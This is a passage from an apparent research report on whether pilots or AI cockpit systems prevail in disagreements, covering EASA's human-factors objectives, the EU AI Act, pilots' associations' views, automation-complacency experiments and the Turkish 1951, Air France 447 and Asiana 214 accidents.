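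HF-05 applies when a pilot under heavy workload has fixed on one plan and stopped considering others. The system must be able to recognise that the plan is poor, propose a better one and give reasons. If the pilot rejects the proposal, the system must be able to "process and act upon" the rejection. EASA does not define this phrase in the objective. It could mean dropping the subject. It could also mean making another proposal, since HF-08 requires the system to offer alternatives and support its positions.

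Whether a pilot's rejection is final matters much more for a system that can act than for one that only gives advice, where repeating the advice just takes up the pilot's attention. The original MCAS paused when the pilot trimmed, then resumed, and a designer could have described even that as acting upon the pilot's input.

A related objective for abnormal situations, HF-06, requires the system to act on the pilot's arguments as well as rejections. Under EASA's guidance, the right response to a fault may be to withdraw the AI system from use. The system should then tell the pilot what else will be lost, because the pilot may not know which other tasks depended on it.

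HF-07 requires the system to be able to detect a poor decision by the pilot when time is short, alert the pilot and help. The guidance suggests that the system could recognise time pressure from the phase of flight, the pace at which the pilot operates the equipment, or stress in the pilot's voice. EASA acknowledges that a decision can be judged only against the information and goals the person had at the time. The objective does not give the system power to block the pilot's decision.

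The collision at Überlingen shows that an alert may not be enough. The Tupolev crew received correct TCAS instructions but followed the controller instead. Another warning from an AI system would have added a third source of advice without making clear which one took priority. An alert under HF-07 is most useful if the crew already have a rule for what to do when they disagree with it.

HF-09 requires the system to be able to change who does which task "and/or" to accept such a change. In a human crew, airline policy defines the roles of pilot flying and pilot monitoring. With a collaborative AI system, EASA expects the roles to be defined during development, which gives the manufacturer more influence over them. EASA also wants the system to be able to adjust tasks during the flight, with both sides kept informed.

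Read literally, HF-09 would allow a system that reassigns tasks on its own. It does not give the pilot priority when the pilot wants to take back a task that the system would otherwise keep. The definition of level 2 fills part of this gap by letting the pilot intervene in every action. But stopping one action does not necessarily return the whole task to the pilot, so a captain who stops one radio call may still find the system making the next.

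The objectives also let the pilot intervene before any decision. Under the guidance for HF-03, the pilot can ask the system to change its picture of the situation. A captain who knows that a runway has just closed could correct the runway's status in the system, which would change every recommendation based on it. This may be a more effective override than rejecting the recommendations one by one, but only if the pilot can see which facts the system is using.

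### What is binding now

Manufacturers must meet the existing certification standards that apply to their aircraft and any special conditions a regulator sets for their project. The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, binds the EU bodies that write aviation rules. EASA's concept papers and draft rules, the FAA's AI roadmap and the industry's technical standards are not binding by themselves.

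Special conditions are the main way guidance can become compulsory before there is a general rule. A regulator writes them when an aircraft has a novel feature that the ordinary standards do not cover, and the applicant for that project must comply with them. EASA was already applying its first two AI concept papers this way when it published its AI Roadmap 2.0 in May 2023. A manufacturer may therefore have to meet objectives that are still only guidance for everyone else.

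#### The European proposals

EASA is turning Issue 02 into general rules through task RMT.0742. The task's terms of reference, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, divide the work into a general framework, methods of complying with it, and changes to the rules for particular parts of aviation. EASA plans to amend the regulations on airworthiness, air operations and aircrew, among others. All three matter for override because it depends on the equipment, the procedures and the pilot's training.

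EASA published the first proposal, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. It contains what EASA calls detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness, which cover levels 1 and 2, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*. 120magl's blog post *Christmas Challenge* identifies a draft article on human-centred design, DS.AI.170, which would be a natural place for requirements on intervention.

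EASA told Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* that the proposal would initially restrict how critical an AI system's function can be. Issue 02 already excludes machine-learning components from the two strictest classes of software and hardware, which are for functions whose failure could have the most serious effects. EASA said the proposal would also prevent systems from continuing to learn in service. A system's behaviour would therefore change only with a documented update, and what pilots had learned about its weaknesses would stay valid until then.

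*EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reported that EASA planned to issue its second proposal, for particular parts of aviation, in 2026. At the end of May, EASA's *Notices of Proposed Amendment (NPAs)* did not include it, and the newest entry concerned aerodromes. In September, Ryan still described the agency as moving towards domain-specific requirements. Until those requirements exist, no general European rule will connect the AI levels to a cockpit control or a crew procedure.

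On 3 June 2026 EASA also released Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper, which extends the guidance to level 3 and covers operations in which the human is remote or absent. EASA took comments on the draft until 12 August.

The draft describes two forms of oversight for level 3, according to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post about the draft's opening chapters. In remote oversight, a person intervenes when the system raises an alert. In delegated oversight, a separate technical system oversees the first by imitating what a watchful person would do. Delegated oversight could react faster than a person and would not get bored. But a second machine, instead of a person, would override the first, and the protection would depend on the two machines not sharing blind spots.

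These applications may be years away. In October 2024, EASA was aiming for level 2 around 2035 and did not expect autonomous systems in commercial aviation until after 2050.

#### The EU AI Act

Article 14 of the AI Act comes closest to a general legal requirement for override. It requires that people be able to oversee a high-risk AI system effectively while it is in use. The system's design must let them disregard, override or reverse its output, and stop it in a safe state. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias, which the Article mentions by name.

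Article 14 of the EU AI Act applies to an airliner's systems only indirectly, through Article 108, which amends the EU's basic aviation regulation. Under that amendment, the European Commission must take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 14, into account when it adopts certain rules on AI systems that are safety components. These rules cover airworthiness, air traffic management and drones.

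The phrase "take into account" allows the requirements to be adapted, and aviation needs some adaptation. A stop button can bring a factory robot to a safe halt, but an aircraft has to keep flying after its AI system stops, so a safe state has to include a pilot or another system ready to take over.

The timetable and wording of the rules were under revision in early 2026. In late 2025, the European Commission gave August 2026 or August 2027 as the starting date for most provisions on high-risk systems. The Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) contains member states' March comments on a draft that would amend both the AI Act and the basic aviation regulation.

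#### The FAA and the industry standard

The FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance sets out principles for the agency's work and creates no requirements for override. It distinguishes learned AI, which stays fixed after training, from learning AI, which keeps changing in service. It also advises against personifying AI, because responsibility for a system belongs to people. EASA's language of teaming and collaboration is harder to reconcile with that advice, although EASA avoids attributing "awareness" to a machine and calls the machine's picture of events a "situation representation".

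The FAA has since helped develop EASA's NPA 2025-07 as part of a group that included Boeing, Thales, CAE and Amazon, according to Halldale's *Amazon is Shaping Your AI Training Framework*. This may help keep the US and European systems compatible, but it does not commit the FAA to adopting EASA's levels.

Two standards bodies, SAE in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe, have been developing a joint standard, which SAE calls ARP6983 and EUROCAE calls ED-324. It describes a process for developing and certifying aeronautical products that use machine learning. The standard is voluntary, but a regulator can accept it as a way of meeting a rule, and EASA intends to draw on the joint committee's work. The standard can support a claim that engineers trained and tested a model properly, but the regulator has to decide separately whether the pilot or the model prevails in flight.

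### The pilots' associations: options, never a fixed outcome

The European Cockpit Association (ECA) and the International Federation of Air Line Pilots' Associations (IFALPA) would allow AI less authority than EASA does. In *Artificial Intelligence in civil aviation* (2025), they say an AI system should present options to a pilot and "never a fixed outcome". It should show how it selected the options and how confident it is in them. The pilot should choose one, or none, and initiate any action. The pilot must also be able to override any automation that receives input from the AI system.

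Level 1A is compatible with this position. Level 1B is compatible if the system offers a real choice, but EASA also applies that level to a system that suggests a single radio frequency for the pilot to accept or amend. It is debatable whether one suggestion and a right to refuse it amount to "options". At level 2A, the position would allow a system to configure the aircraft after the pilot had chosen an approach and told it to begin, but not to decide by itself to continue a landing. The position rules out the automatic decisions that define level 2B.

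The associations and EASA both want the pilot to be able to override the AI, but they disagree about whether it needs the pilot's agreement before it acts. The associations' rule requires that agreement, while EASA's level 2B lets the system's choice go ahead unless the pilot objects. The associations' rule therefore protects a pilot who has not noticed something or has not had time to think about it, whereas level 2B depends on the pilot noticing in time.

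The associations also argue that if a pilot and a system share a decision, it may be unclear who is liable for it, and pilots may protect themselves instead of making the best decision. For example, a captain might follow a recommendation they doubt because rejecting it would look worse at an inquiry. EASA responds that accountability does not change at level 2. That position is clear, but it leaves the pilot at level 2B fully accountable with only partial authority. ECA and IFALPA want pilots to have control, understanding and authority that match their accountability, and their argument on this point is strong.

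The associations' rule, "never a fixed outcome", is harder to defend when time is short. A pilot with a few seconds to avoid a collision needs one instruction, and a list of options would be dangerous. TCAS gives a fixed outcome for this reason, and pilots must by law follow it. The associations also want an AI system to have the same authority as any normal aircraft system. But normal aircraft systems already limit a pilot's inputs, change modes and trim the tail without the pilot's approval. Taken literally, the rule would give AI less authority than conventional software has.

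There is a reasonable case for treating AI more strictly than conventional software, because pilots and engineers cannot check a trained model as completely. This would justify a strict rule now and a looser one as the evidence improves. ECA has kept to the strict rule, and told Halldale that rules should not grant AI systems operational authority, "even limited", in safety-critical settings at the current level of maturity.

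Pilots' associations also have an interest in the outcome. EASA's example of level 2B is a virtual co-pilot that would do work their members do now, in an aircraft with a reduced crew. Their argument may still be right, but their interest is a reason to judge the rule by its effects on safety, function by function. Requiring the pilot to agree first does little harm when choosing a diversion airport, because the crew usually has minutes to decide, but the delay could lead to the loss of the aircraft when it has to avoid a collision.

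### What an override-priority clause would have to specify

EASA's levels describe how much authority a pilot keeps in general. To tell a pilot and a designer who prevails in a particular disagreement, a rule would have to settle the following points:

1. The functions it covers, whether or not they use machine learning. Otherwise a function like MCAS would escape it.
2. Who prevails by default for each function, and in which phases of flight.
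3. Any exceptions in which the system prevails, with the reason for each. Coordinated collision avoidance is one candidate.
4. Which actions count as an override. With a system that understands speech, the rule would have to state whether "no, not Geneva" is enough.
5. What the system does while it waits for an answer, how long it waits, and whether silence means consent.
6. How long an override lasts. The rule should state whether the system may propose the same thing again, and whether it may resume the action without the pilot's permission.
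7. How much an override covers: one action, the whole task, or every function that relies on the same data.
8. What remains in control afterwards, and how large a disturbance the change may cause. Section 25.1329 already sets such a limit for autopilots.
9. Whose command counts when two people disagree, such as a captain and a first officer, or a pilot on board and a supervisor on the ground.
10. Whether the override still works when the AI system, its sensors or its alerts have failed.
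11. What the display must show about who is in control, and what the aircraft must record so that investigators can reconstruct the disagreement.

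## What do experiments show about people who monitor reliable automation?

People who monitor a reliable automated system while doing other work check it less and miss many of its failures. Researchers have found this repeatedly in students since the early 1990s, and airline pilots in simulators make the same kinds of mistake. It is much less certain how often a crew would miss a given failure on a real flight, because most of the experiments used simple tasks and automation that failed far more often than certified equipment does.

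### Why a reliable system gets less attention

A pilot can look closely at only one or two things at a time, so checking the autopilot's altitude takes time away from the radio, the weather and the fuel. When the system is reliable, nearly every check finds nothing wrong, so the pilot gradually shifts attention to tasks where it makes a visible difference. The pilot is probably busy with one of those tasks when the system does fail, and is more likely to miss the failure if failures are rare.

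A more reliable system can therefore make flying safer even as pilots get worse at catching its failures. Suppose a system fails on one flight in 1,000 and pilots miss 10% of the failures, which leaves 100 unnoticed failures per million flights. If its replacement fails on one flight in 100,000 and pilots miss 70% of the failures, seven go unnoticed per million flights.

In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) explained why designers should expect this. She wrote mainly about industrial plants, with some examples from the flight deck. When designers think people are unreliable, they automate what they can and leave the operator to do the rest and monitor the automation.

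Bainbridge had two objections to that job. One came from laboratory studies of vigilance, or sustained attention to something that rarely changes. Even a highly motivated person cannot effectively watch a display for more than about half an hour if little happens on it. Monitoring therefore has to be automated with an alarm, and somebody then has to notice if the alarm fails.

Bainbridge's other objection, that the human monitor "has been given an impossible task," would apply even to a tireless observer. A computer can weigh more factors than a person, and faster, so nobody can check its decisions step by step as it makes them. The operator can only judge whether the results look acceptable. But if the designers installed the computer because human judgement was not good enough, human judgement is a poor standard for checking those results.

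Making operators keep a log does not ensure that they pay attention, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Adding artificial failures to keep operators alert would teach them to distrust the system. Automation can hide a developing fault by compensating for it, as an autopilot does when it trims against a steadily growing force. Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously", but a trained model may not.

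Even an operator who notices the failure may not be ready to take over. Plant operators who controlled a process by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who has to take over from automation immediately has no time to do this, and may also have lost manual skill.

### Missed failures

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reported the first experimental evidence that reliable automation leads people to miss its failures. Forty people used a flight simulation on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. They did a tracking task by hand and managed the fuel, while an automated routine monitored the aircraft's systems for malfunctions. The routine missed some malfunctions, which the participants had to catch themselves.

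The routine's reliability stayed constant for some participants, at either a high or a low level, and switched between high and low every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, participants with constant reliability detected about 33% of the malfunctions that the routine missed, compared with 82% for those with changing reliability.

When monitoring was the only task, people caught the failures very efficiently, however reliable the automated routine was, so they could evidently see the failures and knew what to look for. They missed failures when they also had to steer an aircraft and manage fuel, which is strong evidence that competition for attention caused the misses.

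In the constant-reliability condition, participants whose automated routine was consistently poor also became complacent, which complicates the rule that people watch better systems less. People seem to settle on a rate of checking when a system behaves consistently, but not when its behaviour changes.

Bailey and Scerbo (2007), in *Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems*, examined systems whose reliability was closer to that of real equipment. Across two studies, participants flew a simulated aircraft by hand while monitoring automated systems. They monitored a system less well when it was more reliable, when its display was harder to interpret, and when they trusted it more. The display effect matters for AI because checking a recommended diversion takes far more thought than checking whether a needle is in the red.

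### Wrong advice and missing advice

Automation bias researchers call it an omission error when people miss a problem that the automation didn't flag, and a commission error when they follow its wrong advice. Skitka measured both with 80 students for *Automation*, a report for NASA.

The students tracked a moving target with a joystick, pressed buttons as their aircraft passed points on a map, and responded when gauges went into a red zone. Half had an automated aid that announced events and told them what to do. The experimenters warned them that the aid could be wrong, and that the gauges and map were always right. The aid handled 88 of 100 events correctly, failed to announce six, and gave wrong instructions for the other six.

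Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, although the correct information was on the same screen. One participant followed none, and 23% followed all six.

The students followed most of the aid's wrong instructions even though they underestimated its reliability. They thought it announced about 81% of events, when it announced 94%. Telling pilots that a system is fallible may therefore do little to protect them.

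The aid nevertheless improved the overall score, from about 84 correct responses to 89. People using it gave about 11 more correct responses on ordinary events and about six fewer on the events that it handled badly. The score counts every event equally, but in flight the few events that a system gets wrong may be the dangerous ones, so a higher score may not mean greater safety.

A second experiment in the same research programme found that two-person teams were just as likely as people working alone to miss unannounced events and to follow wrong instructions. This challenges the assumption that a second pilot provides an independent check. Both pilots can make the same mistake if they look to the same system first.

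In 1998, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues reported similar errors among professional pilots of glass-cockpit aircraft, in which computer screens replace most of the dials. In one simulated event, the pilots shut down an engine after the warning system falsely reported a fire, even though the other engine indications remained normal. When describing their decisions afterwards, pilots also tended to remember confirming signs that had not been there. This is a problem for investigators, who often have to rely on a crew's memory of why they trusted a warning.

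The experimenters also held some pilots accountable for their performance, but this had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt personally accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors. But Mosier and colleagues found this in a later analysis of the same data, so it may only show that careful pilots both feel accountable and check more.

Later laboratory work distinguished three causes of commission errors. Some people never look at the information that contradicts the aid. Others look at it but give it less weight than the aid's advice, and a third group look at it without taking it in. Displaying this information more prominently could help the first group but may not help the third.

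### What airline pilots do when they monitor

Automation frees some of a pilot's attention, and its designers hope the pilot will use it to plan ahead. *Thoughts in flight* (Casner and Schooler, 2014) tested this by asking 18 working Boeing 747-400 pilots what they were thinking about while they flew an arrival into New York in a full simulator. The pilots had to cross one point at a set altitude and another at a set altitude and speed. They could let the flight management computer plan and control the descent, or enter each altitude and speed themselves.

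Every two minutes, the experimenter asked whether the pilot was thinking about the task at hand, another aspect of the flight, or something unrelated, such as dinner. This produced 144 answers.

| When the experimenter asked | Task at hand | Other aspects of the flight | Unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer managing the descent | 27% | 56% | 18% |
| Pilot selecting altitudes and speeds | 50% | 29% | 21% |
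| Pilot on course to meet the restriction | 26% | 53% | 21% |
| Pilot on course to miss the restriction | 50% | 43% | 7% |
| Nobody operating the automation's controls | 24% | 52% | 25% |
| A pilot operating the controls | 47% | 51% | 2% |

Pilots using the higher level of automation thought ahead more but did not daydream more. At both levels, their minds wandered when the flight was going well and their hands were idle. The experiment is limited evidence about cause, because pilots chose their own level of automation and only 24 of the answers came from the lower level. It also did not measure how well the pilots understood their situation. But it suggests that removing the remaining faults from automation would give pilots more idle time, and so lead them to daydream more.

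*Vigilance impossible* (Casner and Schooler, 2015) reports a second experiment, in which 16 airline pilots acted as pilot monitoring, a job that includes calling out when the aircraft approaches or leaves an assigned altitude. The pilots missed 35 of 142 callouts (25%) while experimenters watched them. Only one pilot made every callout.

Pilots missed many callouts because of other duties. They made 82% of callouts when they were only monitoring, but 42% when they were also talking or operating equipment. They did not postpone these tasks until after a callout, perhaps because controllers and the other pilot set the timing of the tasks.

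The effect of daydreaming depended on the phase of flight. During arrivals, which had few breaks between callouts, pilots made 91% of callouts when they next reported thinking about the flight and 68% when they next reported thinking about something else. During approaches, which had more breaks, the figures were 70% and 92%, respectively. Pilots seemed to wait for breaks before daydreaming. Distraction and daydreaming together could account for only 23 of the 35 missed callouts.

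Two other results suggest that automation is only part of the problem. First, the monitoring pilots' minds wandered about a third of the time whether the other pilot was using the highest level of automation or flying entirely by hand. Second, when the automation was flying, pilots reported unrelated thoughts 41% of the time as pilot monitoring but 21% as pilot flying, although the two jobs then looked much alike. Being assigned to monitor may itself make pilots feel less involved. A captain supervising an AI co-pilot would be the monitor for much of the flight.

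The pilots' performance did not decline over time, contrary to what Bainbridge's half-hour limit might suggest. The flight segments averaged only 16.5 minutes, but laboratory studies usually find most of the decline within the first 15. Casner and Schooler attribute the difference to the other duties that kept interrupting the pilots. These interruptions broke up long periods of monitoring, but also caused many of the misses.

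### Does a failure do more harm when the system was doing more?

A 1995 experiment tested whether automation leaves people less able to cope when it fails. The experimenters used an expert system, a program that applies rules written by people, to automate a navigation task. After the system failed, participants who had relied on it heavily took longer to make decisions and had lower situation awareness. They still perceived the basic facts but understood less of what those facts meant. The experimenters attributed this to participants watching the system work out the situation instead of doing it themselves. Participants who had kept more control over the decisions lost less awareness.

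A 2014 meta-analysis combined this experiment with 17 others that compared different degrees of automation. It counted a system as more automated if it did more of the same function or also took on a later one, such as deciding as well as analysing. It reported results as Kendall's tau, a correlation that runs from −1, when a measure always fell as the degree of automation increased, to +1, when it always rose.

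- Performance while the automation worked: +0.51
- Performance after it failed: −0.34
- Situation awareness: −0.29
- Workload as participants rated it: −0.24, just short of statistical significance

Researchers call this pattern the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree has farther to fall. There is less evidence that automation worsens performance after a failure than that it improves routine performance. Only nine of the experiments measured performance after a failure. Five found that it got worse as automation increased, while the other four found no relation or some improvement. Tau also measures how consistently results point in the same direction, so designers cannot use it to estimate how much performance a crew would lose.

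When the automation failed, it failed completely, and participants had to do the whole task by hand. This resembles an autopilot disconnecting more than an AI system that keeps working but recommends the wrong airport, where the pilot first has to notice the error.

Automation failures were most likely to harm performance when the automation went from analysing information to helping choose an action. EASA separates levels 1A and 1B at about the same point. The meta-analysis therefore gives some support to EASA's decision to treat a system that recommends a diversion airport more strictly than one that displays the weather. It also suggests that leaving the final choice to the pilot, as level 1B does, may not be enough to prevent this harm.

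Researchers dispute whether any of this applies to experts doing complex work. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested expert operators on realistic tasks in a full simulator of a nuclear power plant. They did not find the predicted trade-off between routine performance and performance after a failure.

In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues defended the meta-analysis, which three of them had co-written. They objected that the nuclear study had used an unsuitable kind of automation, had not measured routine performance, and may have had too few participants to detect the effect. In a separate exchange, Jamieson and Skraaning argued that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones, so researchers cannot use results from simple tasks to predict how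 people will perform in complex systems.

Both criticisms have merit. A small study that finds no effect is weak evidence that experts are immune. But a manufacturer cannot predict from the meta-analysis how a trained crew will perform on a particular flight deck, and would have to test that directly.

### The dispute over complacency

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki, who studied how people supervise machines, argued that missing a failure does not by itself show complacency. Someone with several tasks has to divide their attention, and even the best division leaves each task unwatched some of the time, when a failure can happen.

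A check on automation is worth making if *p* × *L* is greater than *c*, where *p* is the chance that the check catches a failure, *L* is the harm that catching it would prevent, and *c* is the harm from taking attention away from other tasks. If failures become ten times rarer, *p* and the expected benefit of a check both fall to a tenth of what they were. A sensible person then checks less often and misses a larger share of the failures. On this view, a researcher can call someone complacent only after showing that they checked less often than the best strategy required.

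*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* used data from an earlier experiment to compare participants' monitoring with the best checking strategy under a model. That strategy was the same however reliable the automation was. Participants with constant, highly reliable automation used a less efficient strategy than the others, which is consistent with complacency. But their monitoring became more efficient over time, whereas growing complacency should have made it less efficient.

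Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel criticised the concept of complacency more broadly in 2004, calling it a folk model, an everyday label that seems to explain behaviour but only renames it. An investigator who finds that a pilot missed a warning calls the pilot complacent, then gives complacency as the reason for the miss. No observation could prove such an account wrong. *The ironies of human factors* (2025), a paper on Dekker's website, extends the criticism to the whole field of human factors, which it says treats variation in human performance as a liability. It argues that few of the field's own solutions would work without that variation. The readiness to shift attention that makes a pilot miss an autopilot fault also lets the pilot deal with a fuel leak when the autopilot seems fine.

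Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens replied to this criticism in 2008, defending the concepts of situation awareness, mental workload and trust in automation. They argued that each is distinct from performance, that researchers can measure it separately, and that it leads to predictions that experiments can disprove. For example, a pilot may have good situation awareness and still fly badly, or have poor awareness and fly well by luck.

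Researchers can test whether complacency caused a missed failure if they record how people check a system, through their eye movements or the displays they open, as well as what they miss. If someone checked often and still missed the failure, that would count against complacency as the cause. When an investigator knows only that a pilot missed something, that does not show the pilot was complacent.

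The experimental findings hold even if Moray and Inagaki are right. Their argument explains why attention should move away from a reliable system, and they dispute only whether the person has done anything wrong. But a rational pattern of checking can still be too weak for a safety function that depends on it. It is also rational only if the pilot has a fair idea of *p* and *L*. A pilot who has never seen a particular failure has little basis for estimating how often it happens, and that failure may destroy the aircraft.

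### From students to airline crews

Experiments with students are good at establishing causes because an experimenter can randomly assign people to different kinds of automation, make it fail many times, and compare the results. Such controlled experiments found that people miss failures mainly when they have other tasks, and there is no obvious reason why pilots would be different. Studies of airline pilots also make it hard to argue that licences and experience remove the problem.

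The miss rates in these experiments cannot be applied directly to airline pilots. Skitka's aid mishandled 12 events in little more than an hour, whereas the software flaw that pitched Qantas flight 72 down had not done so on any other flight in more than 28 million hours. If rarity makes failures harder to catch, students who see several failures in an afternoon may do better than a pilot who sees one in a career. But airline pilots also have alarms, procedures, recurrent training and their own lives at stake, all of which may help them catch failures. The experiments do not show the net effect of these differences.

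A pilot can be surprised by a particular failure only once, so an experiment in even a better simulator would get about one useful result from each participant. If six of 18 pilots missed a failure, the measured miss rate would be 33%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 13% to 59%. To claim that pilots would miss no more than one failure in ten, a manufacturer would need to test a much larger group of pilots who did not know that a failure was coming.

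## What do accidents and everyday airline flying show about over-reliance?

Unlike the experiments, accident investigations examine trained crews who were using certified equipment and faced a failure that nobody on board expected. Flight recorders let investigators compare what the automation did with what the pilots said and did, often to the second. In three accidents between 2009 and 2013, an airliner that could still fly lost the speed it needed while two pilots sat at the controls. The automation kept working on false data on a Turkish Airlines flight, switched itself off on an Air France flight, and worked as designed on an Asiana flight, where the pilot expected it to do something else.

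### Turkish Airlines flight 1951

On 25 February 2009, a Turkish Airlines Boeing 737-800 crashed in a field 1.5 kilometres short of a runway at Amsterdam, killing nine of the 135 people on board. The first officer, who was new to the 737, was flying the aircraft under the captain's instruction. A third pilot sat behind them to point out anything they missed.

The 737 has two radio altimeters, which measure height above the ground by timing the echo of a radio signal. The left one read −8 feet but registered no fault, so no warning appeared. The autopilot in use took its height from the right altimeter, which was correct, but the autothrottle used the left. According to the Dutch Safety Board's *Crashed during approach, Boeing 737-800, near Amsterdam Schiphol Airport, 25 February 2009* (2010), controllers had brought the aircraft in above the ideal descent path, so the crew had to descend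 and slow down at the same time. When they selected a descent, they met the last condition for "retard flare", a mode that closes the throttles just before touchdown.

| Local time | What the automation was doing | What the displays showed | What the crew were doing or expecting |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 10:24:20 | The autothrottle closed the thrust levers | RETARD, instead of the usual speed mode | Expecting to descend and slow down |
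| 10:24:46 | The autopilot joined the descent path at about 1,300 feet | RETARD | Expecting to slow further for landing |
| 10:25:23 | The thrust levers stayed at idle | Speed falling below the selected 144 knots | Working through the landing checklist |
| 10:25:38 | The autopilot kept raising the nose to hold the path | A flashing amber box around the speed | Finishing the checklist |
| 10:25:47 | The stall warning shook the control columns at 460 feet | A speed of about 107 knots | Starting to recover |

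The first officer apparently began to push the thrust levers forward within a second of the stall warning. The captain then took control, and the autothrottle, which was still on, pulled the levers back to idle. One of the pilots disconnected the autothrottle, but nobody selected full thrust until nine seconds after the warning. By then the aircraft had stalled too low to recover. In simulator tests, selecting full thrust immediately after the warning allowed the aircraft to recover.

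The Board's main conclusion included the crew's failure to monitor the aircraft and recognise that its speed was falling and its nose rising. The Board also found that the captain should have abandoned the approach at 1,000 feet because the aircraft was not yet ready to land. But it faulted design and training too. It questioned whether visual warnings of low speed were enough, recommended that regulators assess an audible one, and criticised rules that let captains go for years without practising recovery from an approaching stall.

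The crew knew about the altimeter problem. The captain had mentioned it during the descent, and the safety pilot mentioned a failure again about 70 seconds before the stall warning. They had reason to think it did not matter, because 737 pilots could not have learned from any manual or course that the autothrottle used the left altimeter even when the right autopilot was flying. The display was also ambiguous. In *Report of the Flight Crew Human Factors Investigation*, a study for the Board, Dekker (2009) pointed out that the word RETARD stood for two modes. The descent mode normally leads to another mode in which the autothrottle protects the speed, but the touchdown mode gives no such protection.

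For about 70 seconds, the aircraft did what the crew wanted. After that, they had to notice that the speed had not stopped falling and the mode had not changed. Dekker called this the discovery of a "non-event", which research has found to be very difficult when a system has so far behaved as expected. He objected to Boeing's advice after the accident, which told crews to monitor their instruments carefully. In his view, this advice contradicted decades of research and still allowed a single sensor fault to start the same sequence.

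The Board used some of this analysis but did not publish the study at the time. According to The New York Times' *A Decade Later, Dutch Officials Publish a Study Critical of Boeing*, the Board published it more than a decade later, a day after a newspaper investigation reported that the Board had left out or played down the study's key findings. Albright (2016), in *Case Study Turkish Airlines 1951*, made the opposite complaint, that the investigators blamed Boeing and treated the crew "as if they were bystanders". The recordings support the Board's account of what the crew missed and Dekker's explanation of why it was easy to miss.

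### Air France flight 447

Air France flight 447 was crossing the Atlantic from Rio de Janeiro to Paris on 1 June 2009 when ice crystals probably blocked its airspeed probes. The captain had left the cockpit about eight minutes earlier, and two copilots were flying the Airbus A330. All 228 people on board died. BEA, the French investigation authority, describes the accident in its *Final Report on the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012).

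At 2:10:05 UTC the autopilot disconnected, then the autothrust. The speed on the left display dropped from about 275 knots to 60, and the flight-control computers switched to alternate law, which has no stall protection. The pilot flying took over and raised the nose to 11 degrees within ten seconds, so the aircraft began to climb. The other copilot called out that they had lost the speeds, then read a series of system messages. The messages included no warning that the airspeed was unreliable, and the crew never started the procedure for it.

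The monitoring copilot saw the climb and told his colleague several times to descend. The pilot flying lowered the nose, but not enough. The left display showed the correct speed again after 29 seconds. At 2:10:51 the stall warning began sounding continuously. The pilot flying selected full thrust and kept pulling the nose up, and the aircraft reached about 38,000 feet before it began to fall.

When the captain returned at 2:11:42, the aircraft was descending at about 10,000 feet per minute. Moments later the measured speeds became invalid and the stall warning stopped, although the aircraft was still fully stalled. When the pilot flying later pushed the nose down, which was the right response, the speeds became valid and the warning started again. The crew could easily have taken this as a sign that pushing down was wrong.

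Investigators can only infer what the pilot flying believed. BEA thought he might have feared that the aircraft was going too fast, since he said "I have the impression we have speed" and tried to extend the speedbrakes. He may also have shared a common belief that the aircraft could not stall, although its protections prevent a stall only in normal law. The flight director had reappeared on his display with guidance for a climb of 1,400 feet per minute, and he probably tried to follow it. The procedure for unreliable airspeed tells pilots to switch the flight director off to prevent this.

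The autopilot announced its own disconnection, so the crew did not fail to notice an autopilot fault. Their over-reliance, if that is the right word, lay in following guidance that no longer suited the situation and trusting a protection that was no longer active. BEA also cited the monitoring pilot's late recognition of the climb and the lack of training in flying by hand at high altitude. Cockpit noise made things worse, with an altitude alert sounding for 34 of the 46 seconds between the autopilot disconnecting and the continuous stall warning.

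### Asiana Airlines flight 214

On 6 July 2013, an Asiana Boeing 777 struck a seawall while landing at San Francisco, and three of its 291 passengers died. The US National Transportation Safety Board reported its findings in *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall, Asiana Airlines Flight 214* (2014).

The aircraft was too high on a visual approach. To descend faster, the pilot flying selected an autopilot mode called flight level change. The altitude set on the control panel was higher than the aircraft's, so the automation began to climb instead. He disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers to idle. This put the autothrottle into HOLD mode, in which it does not control speed. He did not note the change, and neither did the instructor beside him or the pilot observing.

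At 500 feet the speed was correct, at 137 knots, but falling. The engines were at idle, and the aircraft was descending at about 1,200 feet per minute when about 700 would have been right. Under the airline's procedures, the crew should have begun a go-around, abandoning the landing and climbing away. They realised at about 200 feet that they were low and slow, but did not begin a go-around until they were below 100 feet, when the aircraft could no longer complete one.

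The NTSB's probable cause included inadequate monitoring of airspeed and the pilot's unintended deactivation of automatic speed control. The NTSB attributed the poor monitoring to expectation, workload, fatigue and reliance on automation. Boeing's documentation and Asiana's training had described the autothrottle and autopilot inadequately, which made a mode error more likely. The pilot flying also lacked adequate training in visual approaches, and the investigators wanted Asiana to encourage more manual flying.

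When the NTSB released its findings, its acting chairman said the crew had "over-relied on automated systems without fully understanding how they interacted", according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *NTSB* (2014). The crew's incomplete understanding matters as much as their over-reliance. People in the complacency experiments knew what the system did but checked it too little, whereas the Asiana pilot was relying on a function he had unknowingly turned off. More frequent checks would have helped in both situations, but better knowledge of the modes would have helped only the Asiana pilot.

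### What the investigators named

| Factor | Turkish Airlines 1951 | Air France 447 | Asiana 214 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure to monitor | Speed and nose position | Climb recognised late | Airspeed |
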